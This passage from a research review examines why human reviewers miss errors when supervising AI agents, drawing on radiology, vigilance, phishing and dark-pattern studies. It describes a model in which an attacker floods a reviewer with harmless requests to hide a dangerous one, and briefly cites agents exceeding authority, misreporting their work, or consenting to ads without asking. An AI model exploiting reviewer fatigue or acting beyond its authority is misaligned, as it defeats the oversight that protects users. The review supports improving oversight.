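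The benefit was also limited to the kind of target planted. When all the planted targets were Ts, students found more real Ts but no more real Os. A reviewer who practises on planted wrong dates may therefore get no better at noticing ticked donation boxes.

Evidence from more realistic tasks is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets more often, but they also raised false alarms. This result differs from Becker and colleagues', perhaps because people rarely mistake an L for a T but may well mistake a harmless object in a crowded suitcase for a weapon. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did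 not improve cancer detection over having two people read each image.

In agent review, the planted problems would have to look like real ones and cover several kinds, such as wrong dates, extra items, changed totals and misleading log entries. They would also have to be harmless if missed, so a planted wrong order would need to be a copy with no connection to the payment system. Evans and colleagues took similar care with their mammograms, inventing names and patient numbers, keeping the results out of official records, and telling radiologists that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it.

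A few planted problems are enough to measure how much reviewers miss, and using only a few makes reviewers less likely to recognise them as planted. Reducing misses takes many more, since Becker and colleagues concluded that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone. In their first experiment, the planted displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 per cent. If one agent order in 100 is wrong, reaching 25 per cent would take 32 planted problems for every 100 real orders. A company with full-time reviewers might accept that, but someone who uses an agent to buy museum tickets twice a year would not.

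Reviewers should probably get feedback only on the planted problems. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when people received feedback on every trial. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which may lead people to expect nothing. A message such as "Correct, this order was fine" after each approval could have the same effect on reviewers.

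Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting errors to check people who oversee agents. A reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. It might also encourage reviewers to look for the planted errors instead of the real ones.

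### The second problem on a page

Suppose the agent has picked the wrong Saturday and left the donation box ticked. A reviewer who notices the wrong date may be less likely to notice the box. Psychologists call this a subsequent search miss. Radiologists used to call it satisfaction of search, because they assumed that people were satisfied with their first discovery and stopped looking.

Eye tracking showed that this was rarely the main reason. Samuel and colleagues had radiologists look at chest X-rays with one or several abnormalities for up to 30 seconds. According to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, the radiologists had looked at about 90 per cent of the abnormalities they missed. Recognition errors were 20 per cent more frequent with several abnormalities than with one. In simpler displays of letters, people had looked at only about half of the second targets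 they missed, perhaps because those targets could be anywhere, while radiologists know where abnormalities tend to occur.

The review discusses three explanations, each with some support:

- People do stop too early in some cases. Those who searched for less time after finding one target were more likely to miss another.
- The first target sets an expectation. People missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first.
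- The first target uses up attention and working memory. People were more likely to miss a second target if they looked at it within about 200 to 500 milliseconds of looking at the first, or if it was in a cluttered area.

At four fixations a second, that interval covers only the next fixation or two. A reviewer who has just found a wrong date may therefore be least attentive to whatever is beside it, such as the number of tickets or the total on a checkout page.

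The size of the effect is uncertain because researchers have measured it in ways that exaggerate it. People usually find the easier of two targets first, so the second is harder on average than a target that appears alone. The review compares four ways of calculating the effect from one set of data. All four showed an effect, ranging from 0.93 to 1.63 standard deviations.

The most promising remedy is to remove the first target. In experiments with letters, people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared as soon as they found it. When the same display returned later without the first target, they found the remaining one as often as if it had always been the only target. Similarly, after a reviewer rejects a wrong date in an order, the agent could correct the date and present the whole order for a new check.

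### Unexpected objects and unnoticed changes

People also miss things they aren't looking for. The gorilla that most radiologists missed in the lung scans is an example of inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something conspicuous while attending to something else. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe borrowed the idea from an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, in which people following a ball game often failed to notice an actor in a gorilla suit walk through it.

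*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the radiologists were looking for small, round, white nodules, while the gorilla was big, irregular and black. Searching for one kind of object can steer attention away from objects that look different. Missing the gorilla did the patient no harm, but radiologists are also supposed to report harmful things they weren't looking for, such as a broken rib in a scan for lung cancer.

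A reviewer who is checking a date and a price could likewise overlook a large notice that the purchase also starts an annual membership. A separate question, such as "Does this order include anything the user didn't ask for?", would at least prompt the reviewer to look for additions.

Change blindness is the failure to notice a change. Normally, a change on a screen produces a flash of movement that draws the eye. If the whole picture disappears for a moment, everything seems to move when it returns, so the viewer has to find the change by comparing the picture with memory. Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark demonstrated this in 1997 by alternating two versions of a photograph, each shown for 240 milliseconds, with an 80-millisecond blank in between. People took about 5 seconds on average to find a change to something central to the scene and about 11 seconds for something marginal.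 Without the blank, they typically found changes in about a second.

People who operate complex displays also miss changes on screen. In 2004, Joseph DiVita and colleagues reported that people monitoring a simulated naval combat display sometimes could only guess which item had just changed.

Web pages often go blank briefly while they load. If the total rises from €24 to €29 when the agent moves from the basket to the checkout, the reviewer sees a whole new page rather than movement at the total. The agent may click again before the 11 seconds are up. Alternating between screenshots of the two pages reveals the change only if the software shows no blank or fade in between and the total stays in the same place. If the layout shifts, the software would have to compare the totals and display the difference.

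### Long watches and repeated requests

Attention also declines during a long watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a clock face in small steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed roughly 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

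Watching an agent live resembles Mackworth's task because a click, like a double step, is over in an instant, and a reviewer whose mind wanders for a moment may never see it. An approval request stays on the screen until someone makes a decision, as a suitcase X-ray or a mammogram does, so the reviewer can reread it after a lapse in attention.

Requests have a different weakness, habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. They also skipped reviews when short of time, so an approval didn't necessarily mean they trusted the agent.

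Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on a mode that approves every action automatically. Without it, they could face hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, the request showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files, so even careful reading might not have helped.

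*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of code written by people in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

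The agents may have improved during those seven months, which would make more approvals reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality. They favour habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code also needs fewer comments, so improvement in the agents could also explain this pattern.

### When more requests lower safety

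If every request makes the reviewer a little less careful, asking about more actions could let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, put this idea into a model in June 2026. A program called a guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score. It sends the actions above a certain score to a human reviewer and allows the rest. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on how many requests they have already handled:

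r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Each further request lowers the probability of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, so it is 60 per cent at the 45th request and stays at 20 per cent from the 65th. In the formula, breaks do not help the reviewer recover, and harmless requests are as tiring as dangerous ones.

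Turan applied the model to 125 coding-agent actions. By Turan's own labels, 42 were safe and 83 needed approval or should never have run. The table shows the share of those 83 that went through, either because the guard allowed them or the simulated reviewer missed them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard sends everything |
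| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer every action was worse than sending about two thirds of them, whatever the reviewer's capacity. In the same model, an attacker could tire the reviewer with many harmless actions to hide a dangerous one. A guard that sends the reviewer fewer routine actions delays this but doesn't prevent it.

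However, sending reviewers fewer requests improves safety only if most of the actions the guard allows without review are harmless. In the formula, even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions they see, while nobody catches an action that the guard has allowed. If the guard chose at random, sending everything would therefore give the most expected catches. Two thirds of the actions in the model are dangerous. In ordinary use, dangerous actions would be much rarer, and the model doesn't include the low-prevalence effect.

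No human data support this particular curve. Turan says its shape is an assumption and the result follows from it. The model builds on *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which uses a different curve, with a warm-up before the decline, but also simulates the human. Mackworth's experiment and the code reviews are consistent with some decline, but they don't show where it begins, how steep it is, or whether a reviewer ever gets so tired that asking less would be safer.

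One experiment did vary the number of requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding travel insurance for $12. One group decided on all 18 actions. Another decided on only the 10 that a language model had selected, including all seven unwanted ones.

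The first group spent about 8 seconds on each request and blocked 59.6 per cent of the unwanted actions. The second group spent about 12 seconds on each request and blocked 53.9 per cent. People in a third group wrote rules in advance and received about 11 requests each. Their block rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's, mostly because they approved unwanted actions when the agent asked.

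This is weak evidence against the model, because the session lasted about 11 minutes and 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. But fresh reviewers also miss things. Yan's participants let through about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions even when they decided on each one, so fatigue can't be the only reason reviewers approve actions they shouldn't.

A proper test would give the same reviewers both short and long series of requests, with known problems spread evenly throughout. Planting problems in normal work could provide this data. But each planted problem is an extra request to review, so if the model is right, adding 32 to every 100 real orders would tire the reviewer sooner and might cancel some of the benefit.

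## What people miss when they supervise agents

Most of the misses described so far come from radiologists, baggage screeners and people searching for letters. A few small experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested the reviewer's job directly by showing people an agent's work and recording which problems they missed.

### Supervising an agent on deceptive websites

Dark patterns are interface designs that steer or deceive people into choices against their interest, such as a pre-ticked donation box. Tang and Chen built 16 websites that resembled popular shops, social networks and video services, with one dark pattern on each. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others. Nobody told them the study was about deception.

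Participants supervised a recording of Operator, shown as a split-screen video with its text plan in one panel and its browser in the other. They could pause the video. Letting it play on counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

The table shows the share of participants who avoided each dark pattern. The last column shows what Operator did on the same tasks with nobody watching.

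| Dark pattern | Alone | Supervising | Operator by itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad defaults (options selected in advance) | 33.3% | 80.0% | stopped to ask |
| Trick questions (confusing wording) | 45.5% | 81.8% | stopped to ask |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% | stopped to ask |
| Hidden information (disguised as irrelevant) | 20.0% | 33.3% | stopped to ask |
| Forced registration (an account that only seems necessary) | 40.0% | 25.0% | stopped to ask |
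| Hiding information (here, an extra item in the cart) | 70.0% | 100.0% | avoided it |
| Bait and switch | 70.0% | 91.7% | avoided it |
| Emotional or sensory manipulation | 83.3% | 100.0% | avoided it |
| Nagging | 83.3% | 100.0% | avoided it |
| Visual emphasis on one choice | 90.9% | 100.0% | avoided it |
| Claims of scarcity or popularity | 90.9% | 100.0% | avoided it |
| Social proof (what others supposedly chose) | 100.0% | 90.9% | avoided it |
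| Added steps, choice overload, urgency, shaming | 100.0% each | 100.0% each | avoided them |

Tang and Chen write that people were less likely to fall for the deception in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised an agent, but their figures show an improvement in only ten. In four others, everyone avoided the deception whether or not they were supervising, and in the remaining two, supervisors did worse. The percentages are consistent with groups of 10 to 12 people, so one person can move a result by 8 to 10 points. The drop for social proof amounts to one person. In the task with the largest gain, bad defaults, 4 of 12 people avoided the deception without supervising, compared with 8 of 10 supervisors.

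Operator itself accounts for much of the avoidance under supervision. If it behaved in the recordings as it had behaved alone, a supervisor who never intervened would have avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns. People working alone already avoided those 11 about 90 per cent of the time. On the other five, where Operator stopped to ask, average avoidance rose from 33 per cent for people working alone to 54 per cent for people supervising Operator. That is a large gain, but the deceptions still worked nearly half the time when Operator left the decision to a person.

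The supervisors were also cautious, and often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This let them avoid deceptions they had never identified. Every website contained a dark pattern, so rejecting everything would have earned a perfect score. In ordinary use, most pages are harmless and each unnecessary stop wastes time. The experiment can't show how many good orders these supervisors would have blocked.

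### Attention on the agent's choice

After each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything deceptive. They answered "No" after 59 per cent of the tasks they did alone and 66 per cent of the tasks they supervised. With 22 people and eight tasks each way, the difference is about 12 answers out of 176. Participants therefore avoided more dark patterns when they supervised, but noticed slightly fewer.

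Tang and Chen attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which attention narrows to one part of a display at the expense of the rest. Four participants said they had looked only at the item the agent selected and had overlooked manipulation applied to other products. Two had inspected only the tab the agent opened. Another participant said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." One person accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and realised the bags might be too small.

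The SEEV formula from aviation would predict something similar, since new information keeps appearing where the agent is working and rarely anywhere else. But this evidence comes from interviews, and people are poor at reporting where they looked. The recording may also have caused some of the narrowing, because it showed only the pages and tabs that Operator had opened, and a supervisor who wanted to compare other products couldn't scroll to them. Someone watching a live agent can take over the mouse, though few people may bother.

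Having the plan and the browser in separate panels also made supervision harder. Most participants switched their attention between the two, and some relied on the plan alone. Eight described this switching, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had bought the cheapest product, but wasn't sure. Working out the agent's reasons leaves less time to check the page.

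Tunnelling does less harm when the problem is in the agent's path. If the agent picks the wrong Saturday in the museum's calendar, the error is where the cursor just clicked. A cheaper family ticket further down the page, or a ticked box the agent never touched, is outside that path.

### Preventing problems and catching them

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, used a live web environment instead of a recording. In a study with 48 participants, they compared four strategies for supervising an agent, which differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and how closely the user stayed involved.

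The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users were exposed to more reliably than it affected whether they corrected those actions once visible. With plan-based strategies, the agent took fewer problematic actions, but users didn't become correspondingly better at stopping the ones that remained.

This fits the results with Operator, where the agent's own caution accounted for much of the protection. For the museum tickets, a plan with the line "two tickets, no extras" might help more than having a person review the checkout page. But the plan helps only with problems that somebody anticipated.

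Chen and colleagues also found that users needed both the controls to intervene and the ability to recognise in time that a risky moment called for their judgement. No strategy was best on all the subjective ratings, and the clearest differences between situations were in users' trust in the agent.

### Checking a finished task

Reviewers who read the trace afterwards don't have to keep up with the agent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of trace review, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The pizza order and the tuna recipes described earlier come from the first study, in which participants ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. Together, a participant and the agent got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten, and a question about an aquarium in ten of twelve.

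The aquarium question was how much a family with two small children would save over four visits by buying annual passes. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, where the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Residents have to tick a box on the aquarium's website to get their price, so the only sign of the assumption was an unticked box.

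Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter versions: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants then judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
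| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Paragraph with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each version had its own three tasks, so some of the difference may come from easier or harder questions. Participants' explanations are more informative. Six of the 12 accepted a wrong answer because the agent's procedure seemed reasonable to them. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because it shows that the agent visited the right kind of website but not that it misread the page. Five participants did not open every screenshot for a piece of evidence, and several believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

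For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the trace. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
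| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants made two more correct judgements out of 48 with the new interface, but they didn't find more errors. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that they rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. The saving of 41 seconds is also uncertain, because its confidence interval includes zero. The interval for the rise in participants' confidence only just excludes zero.

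The checklist may have made people too confident. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so any requirement the agent mistakenly reported as met got a green tick. An interface that generates its checklist from the agent's account would repeat the same mistakes.

Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, repeating the arithmetic or comparing a screenshot with the text beside it, and overlooked errors in other parts of the task. They also had a browser, and many used it to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life.

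### Code that passes its tests

*Looks Fine to Me*, the largest controlled study of missed errors in this group, had 36 people each use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained an error that made the automatic tests fail, and a comment pointed out what was wrong. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

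Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result, or 39 per cent. The rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so a different choice of defects could have given a very different total. Beginners fixed 17 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

In the easiest of these tasks, the agent had to add up a member's charges, some of which had been refunded or cancelled. Its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

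The researchers traced how far participants got with each defect. These are the 43 that they failed to fix:

| What the participant did | Defects |
| --- | --- |
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as running the supplied example again | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to correct it | 4 |

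In most cases, participants did check the code, but in ways that couldn't reveal the defect. Reviewers of a ticket order could make the same mistake. They might confirm that the order page has loaded, that the museum's name is right and that the agent reports success, without checking the date.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When silent defects came directly after a task with failed tests, participants fixed 12 out of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 out of 11. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, a single warning early in the day would do little to help a reviewer who then sees a run of good orders.

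### Confident and wrong

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 defects they left in the code. Their confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. In the first round of tasks, it averaged 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for the others. After seeing how their first solutions had done, participants fixed more defects in the second round (51 per cent, up from 28), but their confidence predicted their success no better than before.

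Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work worked somewhat better. The sixteen who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. Comparing ratings between people didn't help, because people use the scale differently. Cause and effect are also uncertain, since finding a defect probably makes people feel they have been thorough.

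Asking reviewers "How sure are you?" before each approval would therefore reveal little about whether they had missed something. In the trace-review study, people who accepted wrong answers with the ordinary trace were at least unsure, rating their confidence at 3.64 out of 7. The new interface removed some of that useful doubt without reducing the number of misses.

Users seem to know that some failures are hard to see. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced users descriptions of 23 kinds of agent failure, from exceeding their authority to misreporting what they had done. The failures that participants considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Participants who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than those who had not.

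These are opinions about scenarios, and nobody tested whether the participants would notice the failures. They may also have rated a failure as severe partly because it is hard to notice. But the effect of experience suggests that showing new reviewers examples of each kind of failure before they start may be an easy way to help.

### Gaze statistics without locations

The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* wore glasses that recorded their gaze. The recordings might have shown whether they ever looked at the faulty lines, but the published analysis instead compares how often and how far people moved their eyes over a whole task.

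Across all participants, people made fewer fixations per minute on tasks where they fixed the defect (147) than on tasks where they didn't (167). Their saccades were also fewer and shorter. But the sixteen people with one success and one miss made about seven more fixations per minute on the successful task, and the differences in their saccades were not reliable. The two fixation results would both hold if people who generally fixate less often are better at finding defects, but each person fixates slightly more often than usual when finding one. After the researchers adjusted for task length and order, the link between fixation rate and success was too uncertain to be useful.

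Time spent on the task differed much more clearly between successes and misses. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. But some of the extra time must have gone on correcting and retesting the code, which only people who had found the defect needed to do, so the figures don't show that people who missed it would have found it with more time.

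Even if fixation rate reliably separated hits from misses, it would not show which part of the screen a person had neglected. Someone who makes 900 fixations in six minutes has a rate of 150 a minute, whether thirty of them land on the line that handles refunds or none do. Two people could also have identical fixation rates, saccade lengths and task times even if one read the faulty line and the other read the task description four times instead.

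To find out what a person looked at, researchers must match each gaze position to what was on the screen at that moment. This is fairly simple with a camera under a fixed monitor. With eye-tracking glasses, they must first locate the screen in the video from the wearer's point of view, then account for scrolling and for windows opening and closing. They can then report whether the person looked at the faulty line, and for how long.

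Without that step, the 43 unresolved defects can't be sorted into search, recognition and decision errors. In 34 cases the participant never produced evidence of the defect, but the faulty code was available in the editor. They may never have looked at it, or may have read it and thought it was fine.

### The missing map

A search found no study that maps where reviewers look while they supervise a computer-use agent, although one may exist. The closest is *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with 72 people who shopped in a prototype online store with the help of a chat assistant. In some tasks, the assistant only made recommendations. In others, it put products in the cart, applied coupons and chose the shipping, and participants could undo its actions. Half of the participants saw only short messages about what the assistant was doing. The other half also saw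 a preview of each action and a reason for it.

The researchers divided the screen into four areas: the chat, the product information, the controls (including the cart, coupons and shipping) and the navigation. Participants who got previews and reasons spent about 5 percentage points more of their time looking at the chat, and the increase was larger when the assistant acted for them. They also looked at the cart or controls about a third of a second sooner after the assistant acted. They did not switch between the chat and the controls more often, and they seem to have switched less when the assistant acted for them.

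An explanation beside the page can therefore draw people's eyes and still help them find the result of an action. But nobody planted errors in the assistant's work, so the experiment doesn't show whether reading the explanations helps people catch errors. Participants undid or changed the assistant's choices about as often with explanations as without. The questionnaire results need some caution, because one reported average is 5.18 on a scale that ends at 5.

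The four areas are also too large to answer the question about the donation box. A participant who checked the shipping option counted as having looked at the controls, even if they never looked at the coupon. Much smaller areas would not have been possible with this tracker, which was accurate to between 0.5 and 1 degree, or 5 to 10 millimetres from 60 centimetres away. A 16-pixel tick box on a 24-inch monitor is a little over 4 millimetres wide. To find out whether reviewers look at such boxes, researchers would need a better tracker, or a page with larger boxes and more space around them.

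Related work on robots doesn't fill the gap either. *Attune* (2026) recorded people's gaze while they monitored two robots and described aloud what they saw. Their gaze shifted most reliably to the other robot when it was handling something precisely or carrying out its task, but individuals differed enough that the paper recommends calibrating any such tool for each person. It doesn't distinguish looks that served the task from looks drawn by something conspicuous. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, used simulated gaze to train software that decides when to highlight events for someone overseeing delivery drones. Their early results depend on how well the simulation matches real people.

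Without a map of where reviewers of computer-use agents look, we don't know whether they look mainly at the agent's cursor, its written account or the parts of the page that matter. The evidence for tunnelling, in particular, comes from interviews with six or seven people. An eye tracker could show whether supervisors look less at the rest of the page than people who do the task themselves, or look at it just as much but don't think about it.

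Recordings of reviewers could also show whether they favour the upper left of the whole display or of the browser panel, and how well saliency models predict their gaze.

The missing recordings matter most for choosing a remedy. Participants accepted 11 wrong answers with each trace-review interface, and without recordings nobody can tell how many of these were search errors, which a better layout might have prevented.

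## How deceptive pages use places people do not check

Researchers have not yet recorded where reviewers look on deceptive pages, but they have recorded the gaze of people judging phishing websites, which imitate a bank, shop or employer to collect passwords and card details. Like reviewers, these people had to decide whether a page was what it seemed. Phishing works largely because people don't check a page's address. Other deceptions work because people leave preset options unchanged, don't scroll or open things, or click before they have seen what is under the pointer.

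### Fine print and choices made in advance

Some pages state the consequences openly, but in small print or beside an option that is already selected. The museum's donation box is an example. It works if the buyer leaves it alone, even if the buyer believes nothing false. Tang and Chen attribute the success of such boxes to the default effect, the tendency to take the easiest course. They also cite research in which people fell for dark patterns they had recognised.

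Agents can misread these options too. In one of Tang and Chen's tests, an agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to subscribe to a content creator. It mistook consent to personalised advertising for a condition of subscribing and agreed to it without asking the user.

A reviewer can't easily catch a pre-selected option in the agent's log, because the log lists only actions, and leaving a box ticked isn't one. For example, the entry "Clicked Pay now" doesn't show that a ticket order includes a pre-selected donation. Review software could instead read the form just before the agent submits it and list every selected option, including those the website selected, which would be a short list for a ticket order.

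### Information that takes a click or a scroll to see

A page can also keep important information out of the first view. A booking fee may appear only at the last step, when people have already spent time on the order and are more willing to accept it. Refund conditions may be below the first screenful, where people look much less.

Most email programs show a link's destination only in a small box when the pointer rests on the link. Zhuo and Recomendable (2024), in *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, tracked people's eye movements as they dealt with phishing emails. People who paid more attention to the sender were less likely to fall for the email, while people who paid more attention to the visible text of the links were more likely to. The writer of the email chooses that text, so studying it doesn't reveal where the link goes. The gaze data don't prove that looking at the links made people more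 likely to be fooled, because people who already believed the email may have looked at a link because they were about to click it.

An agent's log can have the same weakness if it describes a click using the page's own text, such as "Clicked Continue to museum shop". Adding the address that the link opened would give the reviewer information that the page's designer can't word freely.

### Addresses and padlocks

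A fake website can copy everything on the real page except its address. In *Why phishing still works*, Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson (2015) showed 21 people 24 websites, 14 of them fake, and asked them which were fake. Participants recognised only 53 per cent of the fake sites and accepted 79 per cent of the real ones. They took an average of 87 seconds per site, so haste was probably not the main reason for their mistakes.

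An eye tracker showed that participants spent 85 per cent of their looking time on the page's content. They spent 6 per cent on the parts of the browser's frame that carry security information, such as the address and the padlock, and 9 per cent on the rest of the frame. People who looked at the frame more tended to judge more sites correctly, with a correlation of 0.55.

Every participant looked at the address bar at some point, but this was often not enough. Two of the fake sites had the local university's name misspelled in the address, and only three of the 21 participants noticed, although most came from that university. Eight people called one of these sites fake and ten the other, so most of them were right for the wrong reason. Some cited outdated content that was identical to the real site's. Counts of correct answers therefore overstate how many people saw the problem. Participants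 were equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong, averaging 4.25 out of 5.

Looking at the padlock could mislead people, because it shows that the connection is encrypted, and a fake site's connection can be encrypted too. The participant who paid most attention to padlocks accepted every fake bank except one, whose padlock had a warning sign.

Xiong, Proctor and colleagues (2017), in *Is Domain Highlighting Actually Helpful in Identifying Phishing Web Pages?*, tested whether directing people's attention to the address helps them spot fake pages. Participants first rated the safety of web pages without guidance, then rated others after being told to focus on the address bar. The share of fake pages rated unsafe rose from 26 to 42 per cent among 320 people online, and from 16 to 59 per cent among 32 students in a laboratory. The guided ratings always came second, so practice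 may explain part of the gain.

On some pages, the browser also showed the domain, the part of the address that identifies the site, in darker type than the rest. The students looked at the darker type, but it made no significant difference to their judgements. After the instruction, students who saw the darker type rated 69 per cent of the fake pages unsafe, compared with 50 per cent for the others, but with 16 students in each group, that gap could be due to chance. Xiong and colleagues conclude that people didn't know how to use the address even when they looked at it. In the radiologists' terms, many of these misses were recognition or decision errors, which highlighting does little to prevent.

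Thompson, Shelton and colleagues at Google (2019) reached a similar result in *The Web's Identity Crisis*. They showed 1,180 Americans a picture of a Google login page with a tinyurl.com address. When asked to name the website, 85 per cent answered Google and 13 per cent gave the name in the address. The team also tested seven address bar designs, six of them meant to draw attention to the domain, and found no significant difference in how comfortable people felt about logging in.

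People may be less careful with a picture than with their own account, so the team also studied ordinary browsing. Chrome then showed a company's verified legal name beside some sites' addresses. For two weeks, the team hid the name from 1 per cent of users in the study's main release of Chrome. These people submitted forms and filled in card details about as often as a comparison group. The sites were genuine, so the experiment didn't test phishing directly. But if many people had relied on the name, some should have hesitated when it was missing.

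Browsers have since changed these signs. According to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the browser moved the company name from the address bar to a panel that opens on a click, after Apple made a similar change to Safari in 2018. In September 2023, Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon. Google's explanation, quoted by the technology site Thurrott, was that only 11 per cent of participants in a 2021 study correctly understood the padlock. Some people took it to mean that a website was genuine or trustworthy, according to an article for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

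Thompson and colleagues recommend interrupting people with a warning when an address looks suspicious, because few people notice an unobtrusive indicator or its absence. Browsers already show such warnings for known phishing sites, but new sites can go undetected for hours.

Another approach is to make people say where they think a link leads. In *URL Inspection Tasks*, Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025) had 2,673 people in the United States, Germany and Japan play an office worker dealing with email. When they clicked a link, some had to pick out, highlight or type the domain before the page would open. If their answer didn't match the link's real domain, a warning appeared.

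| What happened after a click on a link | Phishing attempts that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| The page opened as usual | 74% |
| People put pieces of the address back in place | 61% |
| People saw the address again and confirmed | 57% |
| People identified the domain | 35% |

Putting the pieces of the address back together made people work with it, but didn't make them compare it with the site they wanted. That comparison seems to explain much of the drop in successful phishing, especially for addresses with a barely visible misspelling, where the rate fell from 79 to 17 per cent. The tasks took 7 to 10 seconds each and annoyed people somewhat, so Lain and colleagues recommend using them sparingly.

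A review interface could use this idea for expensive or irreversible actions. It could have the reviewer enter the date the user wanted and compare it with the date on the order, instead of just showing "Approve this order?" That would help only if the reviewer knew the right date, just as Lain's tasks help only people who know the right domain.

### Clicks that land somewhere else

In clickjacking, a person clicks on one thing but activates another that they haven't noticed. *Tricking Johnny into Granting Web Permissions* (2020) mentions real cases in which people unwittingly liked a Facebook page, reposted a message on Twitter or switched on their webcam.

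In 2012, Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, in *Clickjacking*, measured how often this works and what prevents it. They paid online workers 25 cents for a short task on an unfamiliar website and analysed the results of 2,064 of them. Each person met one harmless simulation, with or without a defence:

- People trying to skip a video advertisement could end up clicking on a button that gave the site access to their webcam.
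- People double-clicking on an ordinary button could end up approving access to their Google account.
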